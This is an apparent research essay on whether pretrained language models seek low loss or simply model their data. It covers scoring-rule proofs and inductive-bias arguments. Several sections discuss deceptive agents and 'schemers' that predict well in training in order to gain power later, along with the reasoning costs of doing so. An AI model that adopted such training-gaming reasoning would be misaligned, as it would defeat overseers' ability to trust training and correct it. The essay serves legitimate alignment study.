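# Loss-seeking and data-modeling predictors: why pretraining cannot tell them apart, and what could

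## What pretraining scores and the two accounts of a trained predictor

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Developers make one by pretraining, which means running a neural network over an enormous collection of existing text, scoring its predictions and adjusting the network so that the scores improve. A base model is the network that pretraining produces, before any further training.

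The way a base model was trained is consistent with two accounts of how it predicts. It may be a loss-seeker, which chooses its output because it expects that output to score well, or a data-modeler, which estimates what text comes next and outputs the estimate without considering a score. Both make the same predictions on existing text, so a good training record is no evidence for either account. They could still behave differently in situations that training never contained.

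### How pretraining works

A network processes text as tokens, which are usually smaller than a word and larger than a letter. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the examples of the prefix "pre", the root "happi", the word "the" and the comma. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and developers train on between 1 trillion and 20 trillion tokens of text.

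At every position in the text, the network outputs a next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

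Cross-entropy loss turns this list into a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Only the true token's probability counts. How the model divided the rest among the wrong tokens makes no difference at that position. Over a whole text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ the loss is

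$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how it turns a context into probabilities.

The training program adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss on the current batch of text, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch. Nobody specifies how the network should predict, so it ends up with whatever computation these steps produce.

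In pretraining, the network predicts each token from the true text before it, whatever it guessed earlier. Suppose the network favors "the" after "So long and thanks for", but the text has "all". The program records the loss, discards the guess and has the network predict the next token from "So long and thanks for all". Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. Because the true text is available at every position, the program can score all the positions of a passage in parallel. David Wheaton concludes in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the output for one token does not affect how the next is scored. A network in pretraining therefore cannot make a later token easier to predict by giving a strange prediction now.

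The loss also comes after the network's prediction. Krishnamurthy reprints code from nanoGPT, a small open-source language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, in which the network first scores every token in the vocabulary. The code then computes a loss, but only if it is given the true next tokens. The training program uses the loss to change the weights, and the network never receives it as input.

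### Selected for low loss, or seeking it

Jurafsky and Martin write that developers "train the model to minimize the error" in predicting the next word. This common phrasing conflates how a model is trained with what the trained model does. Gradient descent changes weights so that loss falls, which is true of every pretrained model by construction. It doesn't follow that the finished network has some representation of loss and picks its outputs to keep it low, and that may not be true. Similarly, natural selection favors squirrels that leave more descendants, but squirrels bury nuts without any notion of descendants.

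A model can also represent loss without aiming to lower it. Base models are trained on a lot of text about machine learning, including articles like Krishnamurthy's, and a model that can continue such text correctly must in some sense represent what cross-entropy loss is. But it may represent loss only as a topic that appears in text, as it does the French Revolution.

The two accounts differ in how the predictor gets from context to output. A data-modeler estimates the probability of each possible next token from the context and outputs those estimates. A loss-seeker makes the same estimates, then calculates the expected loss of the outputs it could give and chooses the one with the lowest. In the four-word example, a loss-seeker whose estimates are the probabilities above would expect a loss of about 1.21 from reporting them unchanged and about 1.39 from giving each word a probability of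 1/4, so it reports them unchanged. The next section gives a short proof that reporting the estimates unchanged always gives the lowest expected loss on fixed text.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes the same pair of policies for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. One policy reports the estimated probabilities truthfully, while the other uses those estimates to calculate which report will score best.

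Loss-seekers and data-modelers differ in what their outputs depend on. A loss-seeker would switch to a different answer if it came to believe that answer would score better, while a data-modeler's output would change only if its estimate of the text changed. Neither definition requires anything like conscious deliberation, and a loss-seeker need not try out candidate outputs one at a time.

Wheaton made a similar distinction in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as DavidW. He wrote that learning to predict future words from past words is "subtly but importantly different" from optimizing for reward or minimizing loss, because the latter might require some awareness that a loss function exists. A network may not have access to this information. The loss is calculated after all of the network's own computation, so a network that aimed at low loss would have to form a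 concept of that calculation in advance. Wheaton thought pretraining was much more likely to produce goals drawn from the tokens themselves. He added that he had thought about this far less than about deception, and that the argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the prompts contain a lot of information about the training environment.

The nanoGPT code confirms his premise about the order of events, but the premise does not establish his conclusion. A network could infer that loss exists even if loss is absent from its input, because so much has been written about it. His alternative may also involve a scoring step, since a model with the *goal* of predicting the next token correctly might still choose its outputs by how accurate it expects them to be. A data-modeler in the strict sense has no such step.

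### Nine candidates and their "cameras"

There are more than two things a trained predictor might be. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long study of how to use predictive models safely, list nine possible internal structures for a language model:

1. an agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss
2. an agent that maximizes its predictive accuracy over the long run
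3. a deceptive agent that wants power in the world and predicts well for the sake of it
4. a general inductor, which weighs every hypothesis about where its data come from
5. a predictive model of the world, with a fixed idea of how the world produces its data
6. a loose collection of heuristics
7. a model of which tokens tend to follow which
8. a simulator that picks a human from a repertoire and imitates that person
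9. an agent that pursues some stand-in for good prediction, such as correct grammar

Hubinger and colleagues then drop the last four, because they think none of these could bring a model to human-level performance across many tasks. They argue that predicting people takes some real optimization, which a collection of heuristics would lack. Token statistics and single simulated authors fail because what people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model the world as well as the writer. An agent devoted to grammar would eventually do worse than one that actually predicts. This argument is about very capable models, so it gives no reason to rule out heuristics in a small one, although they note that even the heuristics view has to allow for some fairly complex mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models.

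Hubinger and colleagues compare the five that remain by asking what "camera" each one tracks and how it turns its prediction of what the camera will show into an output. For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that leads from the world to the training data. Events lead people to write things on the internet, and developers scrape some of it, filter it and cut it into tokens. More generally, a camera is any mapping from the state of the world to the data a model tracks, whether or not that data is text.

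| Structure | What its camera shows | How it gets to an output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimizing agent | The contents of the training set, on the assumption that the model is in training | Picks the output with the lowest loss against what it expects to see |
| Long-run accuracy agent | The prompts it will get over a long period, with their correct continuations | Picks a policy for the whole period, and may predict badly now to make later predictions easier |
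| Deceptive agent | Whatever it wants, for instance the number of paperclips in the world | Picks the output that leads to the most of it |
| General inductor | Many possible data sources, reweighted as evidence comes in | Averages what the possible sources would show next |
| Predictive model of the world | A fixed physical source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Outputs what that source will most likely show next |

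The first row is the loss-seeker. The second is its non-myopic relative, which also aims for good scores on later predictions, and the paper classes both as reward maximizers. The inductor and the world model are both data-modelers, which go straight from an expectation to an output. They differ in how far they generalize, since an inductor may come to give weight to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulated source, while the world model has ruled such sources out. The paper expresses doubt that theory can determine how real models handle this step, and predicts that only looking inside them will. A model of token transitions would also be a data-modeler, so the data-modeling account does not depend on the paper's elimination of the simpler structures.

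The deceptive agent fits neither account well. During training it chooses outputs for their low loss, but only as a means to another goal, and it would stop once low loss no longer served that goal.

The loss-seeker and the data-modeler can differ in what the model takes itself to be predicting (second column) and in what it does with the prediction (third column). A hybrid could track the same thing as the loss-minimizing agent, the training set on the assumption of being in training, but simply output its estimate, which would make it a data-modeler. If such a model did something odd on unfamiliar text, it would be wrong to attribute this to a desire for low loss.

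### Is the objective defined outside the training set?

The loss-minimizing agent's camera has the awkward condition that the model is in training. Hubinger and colleagues include it because low loss has to be measured against something, and after training there is no training set for the next token to belong to.

Participants in an online discussion of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had met the same difficulty. Alignment researchers use "base objective" for the criterion by which a training process selects among possible systems, and one participant asked what GPT-3's was. It might be to predict the next word, to predict it supposing that the text is typical internet text from 2019, or to predict it supposing that the text is drawn at random from the training data, with the sampling weights the developers used. The last version is closest to what OpenAI did, but it leaves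 GPT-3's performance undefined on any prompt from outside the training data, so nobody can say that the model has failed at its objective there.

One reply agreed that the random-draw version was correct and that, for new text, there was no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received, only about what it *would* have received had the text been included. Another participant thought people should instead ask what kind of model they hope to get and why training should produce it. The original questioner answered that the ambiguity was a reason for concern. Someone who expects a model to maximize exactly what its developers trained it for has to say whether that means accuracy on everything, accuracy on the training data or the reward signal itself, and then explain why the model could not have ended up maximizing one of the others.

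That last point seems right, and it applies to both accounts. On new text, a loss-seeker needs some assumption about what its output will be scored against, if anything, and a data-modeler needs one about which source the text comes from. The training data fit many such assumptions equally well.

### One training record, several kinds of conduct

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a simpler example of how this can matter in practice. An experimenter trains a network to sort images into two classes that differ in both shape and color. A rule based on shape and a rule based on color do equally well in training, but they disagree when the experimenter swaps the colors. The networks learned color every time, which nobody could have determined from their training scores.

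A test that separates the two kinds of predictor is easy to set up with images. Testing a language model requires a situation where seeking low loss and estimating the text lead to different outputs, such as one where the prediction affects what happens, or where nobody computes a loss. Historical text contains no cases where the model's own prediction affected what happened. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle trained on such text could learn to predict either the world as its answer will change it or the world as it would be if no one saw the answer, since both policies fit the data. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it could do anything on unfamiliar input.

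## Why fixed text cannot tell the two apart

Unlike a data-modeling predictor, a loss-seeking predictor compares expected losses before it answers. On fixed text, this extra step never changes its answer, because the output with the lowest expected cross-entropy loss is always the predictor's own estimate of what comes next.

### The proof

Suppose a predictor believes that token $i$ will come next with probability $q_i$, and reports the probability $p_i$. If token $i$ does come next, the loss is $-\ln p_i$. Averaging over everything the predictor thinks could happen gives its expected loss:

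$$L(p;q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ splits this into two parts:

$$L(p;q) = \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The first part, the entropy $H(q)$, measures how uncertain the predictor is and does not depend on what the predictor reports. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss the predictor should expect if it believes $q$ but reports $p$.

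This extra loss is never negative. The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the tokens that the predictor thinks possible,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{q_i>0} q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_{q_i>0} (p_i - q_i) \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the $q_i$ add up to 1 and the $p_i$ add up to at most 1. The extra loss is zero only if $p_i = q_i$ for each of these tokens, which leaves no probability for any other token. Expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at $p = q$. A loss-seeker that believes $q$ therefore reports $q$, as a data-modeler with the same belief does by definition.

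Suppose a predictor has beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over a vocabulary of three tokens. The table gives the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, for three possible reports.

| Report | If the first token comes | If the second comes | If the third comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.357 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 0.802 |
| Overconfident (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.105 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 0.972 |
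| Even (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The overconfident report does better seven times out of ten, but it does so much worse the other three times that its average loss is 0.171 nats higher.

Other penalties besides cross-entropy loss have this property. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, is cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. The Brier score is also strictly proper. It is twice the probability given to the correct token minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With the beliefs above, the honest report gets an expected Brier score of 0.54 and the overconfident report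 gets 0.475.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, successfully trained translation and summarization models with the Brier score. They also explain that developers nearly always use the logarithmic score because it is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Researchers usually cite the propriety of a scoring rule as a reason to expect good models. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026), for instance, states that a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that the best-scoring model matches the true distribution. This guarantee specifies which output scores best, but not how a network computes it.

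### What a training record is worth as evidence

Suppose someone has the complete training record of a base model, with every prediction and every loss, and wants to know which kind of predictor it is. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the record:

$$\frac{P(\text{loss-seeker} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{data-modeler} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{loss-seeker})}{P(\text{data-modeler})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{loss-seeker})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{data-modeler})}$$

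If both hypotheses assign the same probability to the record, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 in favor of the data-modeler is still at 4 to 1 after 20 trillion tokens. But a single observation could triple the odds on the loss-seeker if a loss-seeker would produce it with probability 0.9 and a data-modeler with probability 0.3.

Training text rules out many predictors. A predictor with mistaken beliefs about French spelling, for example, will soon have a high loss on French text. But this is true whether it is a loss-seeker or a data-modeler, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two. Nor does it distinguish the deceptive agent described earlier from either of them, as long as the agent keeps predicting well.

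Calibration doesn't show which kind of predictor a model is, though it may seem relevant. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right, and likewise for other probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce roughly this. If a model gives too little total probability to the strings it rates as likely, multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, would lower its loss. Gradient descent should therefore close the gap in any network flexible enough to make such an adjustment. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is noticeably less so.

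A loss-seeker would also be calibrated, because miscalibration would increase its loss. The base model's calibration therefore doesn't establish that it was simply reporting its beliefs. The rescaling argument applies to the network's outputs, whatever computation produces them.

So the prior odds have to come from somewhere else, such as arguments about which computation is simpler. Only evidence from situations where the two predictors behave differently can change those odds.

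### Equal outputs, unequal updates

Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, but gradient descent may still change them differently. The gradient for a weight depends on how that weight affects the output, which depends on the network's internal computation.

Consider a network whose output depends on two weights, $a$ and $b$, only through their product. One copy has $a = b = 1$, and another has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. The product is 1 in both, so their outputs match. Suppose the loss rises by one unit for each unit of the product. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 then makes their outputs differ, because the product becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the first copy and 1.95 × 0.3 = 0.585 in the second.

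Language models contain many such pairs. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position. Its "query" and "key" matrices affect the output only through their product. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) scaled one matrix up and the other down by the same factor in a set of text classifiers. This changed none of the classifiers' answers, but one gradient step at the same learning rate would have changed the product by, to a first approximation, 10 to 23 times as much as without the scaling.

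Internal organization can matter for more than one training step. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, with one unit for positive inputs and a mirror-image unit for negative ones, and trained ordinary networks to fit the same function. They then retrained all the networks on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. The hand-built network still gave good answers for negative inputs, while the ordinary networks got steadily worse. This advantage disappeared when they retrained the networks toward a sawtooth wave, which doesn't fit the hand-built network's symmetry.

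Networks with identical outputs can also respond differently to noise. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly.

It might in principle be possible to identify a loss-seeker by training it further and watching how it changes, but this would require a theory of how a loss-seeker's weights respond to training, and none of this work provides one. Without that theory, a difference in updates is little evidence that two predictors are of different kinds. The two networks in each of Kim's rescaled pairs carry out the same computation in different units, so they must be the same kind of predictor, yet their updates differ.

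Unequal updates affect the prior odds, but they don't make the loss record more informative. If gradient descent tends to strengthen one kind of computation more readily than the other, it will reach that kind more often. Once a network's reported probabilities match the true ones, the average gradient is zero whatever its internal computation. Individual batches still change the weights, though, and may change them differently in the two kinds of network.

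### What the proof assumes

The equivalence depends on five conditions:

- **Proper score:** developers score the reports with a strictly proper rule.
- **No influence:** the report does not affect which token comes next.
- **No trade between positions:** the report at one position does not affect the loss at any other.
- **Shared beliefs:** the two predictors have the same estimate $q$.
- **Enough capacity:** the network can compute its estimate and output it accurately.

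The proof varies $p$ while holding $q$ fixed, which is valid only if the report does not influence the outcome. If it does, $q$ changes with $p$, and the honest report may no longer have the lowest expected loss. A later section covers this case, which is the main setting where the two predictors behave differently.

Under teacher forcing, a predictor cannot lower its loss at one position by changing its report at another. Shao and colleagues write the expected loss of a whole passage as a sum of terms that each depend on the report at only one position, so the sum is lowest exactly when every report is honest.

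Suppose instead that the network's report at one position determined which text it had to predict next, and that the overconfident report from the table led to text with 0.5 nats less loss. A loss-seeker that sought low loss over the whole passage would give the overconfident report, because the extra 0.171 nats at that position would be outweighed by the later saving, for a net reduction of 0.329 nats. A myopic loss-seeker and a data-modeler would both still report honestly. In ordinary pretraining, the network's reports don't affect which text comes next, so it can't make this trade. It may still do some internal work at one position that helps it at a later one, as discussed in the section on experiments.

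Predictors that track different cameras have different beliefs, and so give different outputs. For example, a loss-seeker might assume that developers filtered swearing out of its training set, while a data-modeler estimates what an unfiltered web page would contain. If they swapped beliefs, they would swap answers too. This difference can't last on the training text, because training pushes both predictors toward the text's actual frequencies.

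Beliefs also affect the prior-odds argument. Each hypothesis covers many possible networks with different beliefs, and the probability of the record under that hypothesis is an average over those networks. If loss-seekers tended to have slightly worse beliefs than data-modelers, a good record would be slight evidence against the loss-seeking hypothesis.

The condition assumes that a network has beliefs distinct from its outputs. Oesterheld and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, where they say that their notion of honesty applies only if one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model. If a network has no internal estimate to compare with its outputs, it is unclear what calling it a loss-seeker would mean.

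### When the score is not proper

Suppose developers score a report by the probability it gave to the correct token, without taking a logarithm. With beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the expected score is

$$0.7\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_2 + 0.1\,p_3$$

Each unit of probability placed on the first token adds 0.7 to the expected score, more than on any other token, so the best report puts all of it there. Reporting (1, 0, 0) has an expected score of 0.70, while reporting the true probabilities has an expected score of 0.54. The Brier score avoids this problem by subtracting the squares of the reported probabilities, which penalizes concentrating them on one token.

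Developers do use this improper score, but for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls it "recently popularized". *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with cross-entropy loss for fine-tuning models on worked solutions. The improper score was clearly better on mathematics, where the models were already strong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five sets of problems with it, against 22.7% with cross-entropy. The two were about equal on medical questions, and cross-entropy did better on puzzles unlike anything in the models' pretraining data. These tests measured whether the final answers were right, not whether the probabilities were honest, which may be why an improper score could do so well.

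Right-or-wrong grading of whole answers has a similar flaw. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is only 30% sure still scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

With an improper score the loss-seeker no longer reports its beliefs, so one might expect to see a difference from the data-modeler at last. But training would push the data-modeler toward the same distorted report. A network first computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the average push on the logit of token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, which is zero for an honest report. Under the improper score, Li and colleagues' gradient formula gives an average push of

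$$p_i\Big(q_i - \sum_j q_j p_j\Big)$$

For a network that outputs its actual estimates, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this comes to +0.112 for the first token, −0.068 for the second and −0.044 for the third. Each step raises the probability the network gives the first token, so its outputs drift toward (1, 0, 0) even though it does not model how they will be scored.

At that point the network is better described as a data-modeler with a fixed distortion built into its weights. It no longer outputs its estimate, so it is not a data-modeler in the strict sense. On the training text it would be indistinguishable from a loss-seeker.

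The two could behave differently if the scoring changed after training. Suppose the developers announced a switch to cross-entropy loss, and the model understood and believed them. A loss-seeker that still had its original estimates would immediately go back to outputting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while a network with a built-in distortion would keep outputting (1, 0, 0) until further training changed its weights.

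Label smoothing is a milder case. Developers who use it do not treat the token that came next as 100% correct. They take a small share of the credit, $\varepsilon$, and spread it evenly over all $m$ tokens in the vocabulary, which discourages the network from becoming overconfident. The report with the lowest expected loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three tokens, a predictor whose estimate is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) minimizes the smoothed loss by reporting about (0.663, 0.213, 0.123). The smoothed loss of this report is 0.860 nats, compared with 0.864 for the honest report. Here too, training would lead a network with no scoring step to give the adjusted report.

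How strongly training pushes a predictor to account for the smoothing depends on the scoring rule. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a predictor that is certain which token comes next. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for ignoring the smoothing is infinite. Under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, the predictor would score 0.9010 if it ignored the smoothing and 0.9011 if it accounted for it. They observed that models trained with scores like this can ignore the smoothing, and they attributed this to the loss being flat near its minimum.

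This hints at how the two kinds of predictor might differ. A loss-seeker that knew about the smoothing and calculated precisely would take a gain of 0.0001, while a network that depends on training to adjust its reports might never achieve it. The hint is weak because a loss-seeker that calculated only roughly, or didn't know about the smoothing, would miss it too.

### When capacity runs short

The proof also assumes that the predictor can output $q$. A network with too few weights, or too little computation per token, may only be able to approximate $q$, and then it matters how one measures closeness.

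Suppose a network's internal estimate is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but it can output only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The second is closer to the estimate in ordinary distance, but its expected cross-entropy loss is 1.40, against 1.10 for the first, because the loss is large when an outcome assigned a small probability occurs. A loss-seeker would therefore choose the first, while a data-modeler that used ordinary distance to find the output nearest its estimate would choose the second, at least until training corrected it.

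A loss-seeker with limited capacity might ignore whatever does little to reduce its loss, and this might show up in its errors. Real models do make errors of this sort. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mixture or less, and began to learn them once the share rose above about 30%. At a share of 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

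Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for the space they need. Storing a rare fact reduces loss only a little for the capacity it takes up, so the model uses that capacity for patterns in the web text until the biographies become common enough to be worth storing.

This explanation of why models neglect rare facts doesn't require the model to weigh up its losses. In this analysis, the trained model is the one with the lowest loss for its size, and gradient descent brings the weights close to that minimum. Training would allocate a data-modeler's capacity in the same way, so the loss-seeking and data-modeling accounts both predict that rare facts will be neglected.

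Limited capacity might still slightly favor a data-modeling predictor. Hudson and Treutlein note that under a proper scoring rule, a loss-seeker's extra calculations are superfluous during training. If they used capacity that could have improved the network's estimates, the loss-seeker's estimates would be slightly worse and its loss slightly higher. The size of this difference is unknown, and it could be negligible in a large network.

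A loss-seeker might also distribute its effort differently during prediction, working harder on tokens where that would reduce the loss most. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same number of layers, so it can't use less total computation on an easy token, but it might make more use of its later layers on a hard one.

Researchers disagree about whether models use deeper layers more for harder inputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that models relied more on deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or questions with more steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining the ones it has. In the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-32B, one of their measures put this at layer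 43 for everyday language questions and at layer 46 for both school mathematics and competition problems. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compares individual words and subtasks and reaches the opposite conclusion, that models settle on simple function words in early layers and need later ones for content words, facts and reasoning. Both findings could be right, since averages over a whole task may hide differences between its tokens.

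Neither result favors the loss-seeker or the data-modeler. A data-modeler could also use more layers for hard words, since this would improve its estimates, and a loss-seeker with a fixed stack of layers may have no way to redirect its effort. Effort that depended on the scoring and not on the difficulty of the text would be more informative, for example if a model predicted worse on passages it had reason to think nobody would score.

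## Arguments about which account is more likely when the loss is equal

Loss-seekers and data-modelers do equally well on the training text, so any reason to expect one over the other has to come from how networks learn. Many computations fit the same data, and gradient descent reaches some of them more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias and mostly discuss it in terms of simplicity (how much information it takes to specify a computation) and speed (how much work the computation does on each input).

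### The extra step

Hudson and Treutlein argue that the data-modeler is more likely. Only the loss-seeker takes the extra step of calculating what to report from its estimates. Under a proper scoring rule, this step never changes its answer, so it makes the predictor more complicated without improving its performance in training. Hudson and Treutlein call this only "some reason to believe" that training would produce truthful reporting.

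The argument works better as a reason why training wouldn't build the extra step than as a reason why training would remove it. If a network already outputs its estimates, a calculation that returns them unchanged can't lower its loss, so no gradient favors adding one. But if the calculation is already there and takes almost no computation, no gradient favors removing it either. Damaging it would raise the loss, because the estimates reach the output through it. Someone replying below their post thinks myopia is the more likely outcome, but similarly concedes that "there is no gradient pushing towards it".

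The order in which a network learns these computations therefore matters. A network learns word frequencies and common phrases long before it can represent a loss, so the loss-seeker's scoring step would have to be added to a predictor that already works. How much this order matters is an open question. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers high and low path dependence separately because the inductive biases of machine learning are so poorly understood. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it becomes, which favors the data-modeler. If it is low, training produces much the same network by any route, and the extra step makes the loss-seeker less likely only in proportion to the step's size.

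That size may be small. A model that predicts human writing has to predict gamblers, forecasters and exam candidates, who choose answers by how well they expect them to score. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people, and that training might later repurpose it. Similarly, a loss-seeker might only need to connect its own output to a procedure it already uses to predict others.

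### What a goal costs to encode

Hubinger and colleagues measure a model's complexity by how much description it needs beyond a good world model. Every strong predictor needs the world model, so the remaining complexity is in the goal. A goal such as satisfying human preferences could need a long description, because preferences are complicated. But they write that minimizing cross-entropy loss "should be almost trivial to encode".

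They use this to compare honest predictors with deceptive agents. A deceptive agent can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out from its world model that it should predict well for now. This saves space if the training goal is complicated, but prediction is about as simple as goals get, so the deceptive agent has little or no advantage. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger says that a coherent misaligned model arising from pretraining alone looks "increasingly unlikely".

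The argument that minimizing loss is a simple goal removes an objection to loss-seeking, but it doesn't show that loss-seeking is more likely than data-modeling. A data-modeler needs no such goal, so it avoids even that small added complexity. Hubinger and colleagues group the two together as non-deceptive predictors and expect differences in how they compute their outputs to be "relatively minor".

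*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power later, estimates how few extra parameters a model might need to aim at a concept it already has. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing the model at that concept would take about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky, partly because nobody knows how a network turns a concept into a goal. Still, if a model already represents cross-entropy loss, the number of extra parameters needed to aim at it could be negligible.

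What exactly the model would be aiming at is less clear. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, distinguishes four ways in which people talk about loss:

1. the physical computation that runs on the training computers
2. the mathematical function that this computation implements
3. a loss function that "represents" a goal its designers have
4. an agent that cares about achieving low loss

Turner would keep the first two and drop the third, and asks anyone who uses the fourth to specify what the agent wants. The agent might want a low number in the place where the computer stores the loss, or it might want its predictions to match the tokens that come next, with cross-entropy determining how it trades off errors. Both agents fit the definition of a loss-seeker, but a one-line formula captures only the second one's goal. The first would also have to represent a particular piece of hardware and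 its own relation to it, so the claim that the goal is almost trivial to encode applies much better to the second.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor has to encode its camera as well as the formula. The camera is the route from the world to the data it predicts, and the predictor needs some way of extending it to unfamiliar cases, such as a text with several possible sources or a world where no humans are left to collect data. The simplest solution may be a general inductor, which considers every possible source, because restricting it to ordinary physical sources takes more description. A deceptive agent could avoid this extra description by adopting whatever extension gained it the most power, although it would need a camera for its own goal. They conclude that the relative complexity of the cameras probably determines how likely deception is, and suggest that developers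 collect data as simply as possible.

It is unclear whether the loss-seeker or the data-modeler has the simpler camera. A data-modeler might track certain websites from certain years, which it would have to specify. A loss-seeker might track whatever is in the training set, which seems shorter to specify but requires the model to know what a training set is and that it has one. Capable models may learn this anyway. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the post, argued that the more strictly developers clean their data, the more a model gains from understanding its own situation. Hubinger replied that such understanding does help in pretraining, though less than in reinforcement learning. In any case, a data-modeler could use the training-set camera too, so the camera's complexity favors neither account.

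### The cost of reasoning about the score

A loss-seeker that thinks about scoring at every token uses computation that could have improved its estimate. Carlsmith works through a similar overhead for "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way to gain power. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, or about ten per layer. If a schemer needs ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, that reasoning takes about 0.1% of its computation. In a network of 120 layers with the same number of steps per layer, it would take about 0.8%.

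Carlsmith weighs this extra computation against what a schemer saves by having a simpler goal, which he puts at no more than a millionth of the parameters, and guesses that the computation matters more. A loss-seeker doesn't have even that saving. It has to encode and compute more than a data-modeler, without achieving a lower loss on fixed text.

But a loss-seeker may need far fewer than ten steps. It only has to know that honest reports score best, whereas a schemer has to reason from a distant goal to the usefulness of good predictions and keep checking whether the time has come to act. A loss-seeker might also do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, a possibility that Carlsmith acknowledges for schemers. And it could reach its conclusion early in a passage and reuse it at later tokens. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building controllable AI out of predictive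 models, points out that a transformer's computation at token 64 can use intermediate results from token 32.

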